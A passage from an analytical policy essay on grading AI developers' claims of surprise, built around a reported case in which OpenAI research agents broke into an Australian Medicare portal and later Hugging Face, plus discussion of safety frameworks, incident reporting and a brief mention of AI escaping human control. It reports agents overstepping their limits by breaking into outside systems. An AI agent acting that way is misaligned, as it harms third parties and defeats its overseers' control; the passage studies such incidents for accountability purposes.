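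OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Imitation websites are a poor substitute for the real internet for training an agent to do research, and nearly all runs presumably ended without a break-in. Even so, if only one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that did things their users didn't intend.

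The Australian government's position is less clear-cut than its criticism of OpenAI suggests. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet investigated how the government had handled the breach. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says such incidents were "warnings months ago" and are "a reality now", which counts against any claim that the type of harm was unforeseeable. But the executive summary doesn't identify the warnings or who had received them. It also states that AI developers don't know the full extent of the risks, and that officials were unsure how novel the incident was.

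| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have expected an agent to break into a website during ordinary research | Weak | OpenAI's researchers had described a similar danger, and restricting live access would have prevented it |
| Nobody could have expected a breach of this portal in June | Too narrow to grade | No precaution depended on knowing the portal or the month |
| Novelty explains the delay in telling Australia | Weak | OpenAI had already dealt with a similar breach in July |

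In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented incident", according to the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*. The Medicare breach had happened a month earlier, but OpenAI hadn't found it yet, so "unprecedented" reflected only what the company knew at the time. The Hugging Face breach came too late to show what OpenAI should have expected in June, but it is very relevant to the delay, because by 12 August OpenAI had had several weeks to work out how to deal with the victim of a break-in.

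Kwon gave a more ordinary reason for the delay, saying that OpenAI wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI chose to wait, and Kwon accepted that this was the wrong choice. PM&C found both the timing and the method of the notification inadequate. OpenAI deserves less criticism for the method, because it emailed an address Services Australia had set up for reporting security problems, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email.

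Under the six-question procedure, the breach itself is coded "unclear, but not a surprise". The evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the people who approved live internet access in 2026 had the 2021 paper in mind, and there is little evidence that they didn't know. The most useful documents would be their risk assessment for these research environments, any alerts from before 18 June, and any record of when staff first visited the German wiki.

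### Catastrophic risks that developers have named

Developers will find it hard to claim surprise about some of the worst harms, because they have already described them. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since published safety frameworks that explain how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any.

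These documents are much better evidence than a general list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it judges the danger plausible, measurable and severe, among other conditions. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an OpenAI model helped somebody make a biological weapon, the company couldn't credibly say that it had never considered the possibility.

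A framework is weaker evidence about timing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model could give serious help to a bioterrorist. Its tests would detect this ability 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The model passes. The chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = about 0.5%

If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer could honestly say it had expected the model to be safe. But it knew the test could miss something, and half a percent is a large risk to take when the possible harm is a mass killing. If it released 20 such models with independent risks, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 10%. A coder should record the type of harm as foreseen and accepted, and note that the developer thought it unlikely for any one model.

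A claim that the route to the harm was a surprise is easier to defend. A developer may prepare for a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions, and then face one who steals the model or combines harmless answers from several companies' products. Naming "biological weapons" in a framework doesn't show that the developer had considered these routes. The claim is still weak if a broad precaution, such as good security for the model, would have blocked the route.

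The fourth step is harder when nobody knows of a reliable safeguard. For a system that might escape human control, the only dependable precaution may be to delay building it. People have proposed such a delay, notably in the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. A developer might answer that its rivals would have gone ahead anyway. That answer is about whether the risk was worth taking, and a developer who gives it concedes that it saw the risk.

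Public warnings can also be too vague to be good evidence of foresight. A chief executive who says that AI "could go quite wrong" hasn't foreseen any particular disaster. Such statements may even be a kind of advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful. A coder should give more weight to a warning if the company lost or spent money acting on it, for instance by delaying a release or hiring a team to study the danger.

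### Incentives to write less down

A test that relies on written warnings may discourage people from writing them. A developer that records a danger, goes ahead and later claims surprise risks the grade "contradicted", while one that never discussed the danger will usually get "weak" at worst.

Firms sometimes respond this way. In 2014, US regulators published a General Motors presentation from 2008 that told employees to avoid dozens of words when writing about safety problems, including "defect" and "deathtrap". By then the company was recalling millions of cars over a faulty ignition switch that had killed people. Jurors may also punish careful analysis. *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (Viscusi, 2000) found that mock jurors tended to impose heavier penalties on companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save.

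But a company that writes nothing down makes its own work harder. Engineers need to pass on what they have learned, and insurers and customers ask for risk assessments. Having no records also doesn't help the company prove that a harm surprised it, because it can't show that it ever looked for the harm. Companies are probably most likely to cut back on frank notes about unlikely dangers, which are useful to someone coding the harm but not strictly needed to finish a product.

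One remedy is to make the records compulsory and penalise missing or late ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report the most serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't have covered the German wiki incident.

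Australia may go further. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour by a fixed deadline, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome a reporting requirement. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans in November for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Penalties for reporting late or not at all would encourage disclosure, but penalties based mainly on what the reports reveal would give companies a reason to investigate less.

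American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar system for AI would help developers learn from near misses. It would be less useful to a coder who needs to know which company had received a warning, and a victim's lawyer might never see the report. Legislators could reduce that problem by protecting an employee's analysis of what went wrong while leaving the underlying test results open to the courts.

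Voluntary disclosure avoids some of the legal difficulty but leaves the company in control of what it discloses. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, lets the company decide which cases meet its criteria. OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach a month earlier, but the public first heard of it from the Australian prime minister.

Coders can slightly improve companies' incentives through their coding rules. They can record whether a company had carried out a risk assessment, and treat the lack of one as evidence of poor care if similar companies usually did them. They can also distinguish a company that wrote down a danger and reduced it from one that wrote it down and did nothing, even though both foresaw the harm. Only a thorough search can support a claim of surprise, so a company is most likely to be believed if it kept dated records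 of what it looked for, including searches that found nothing.
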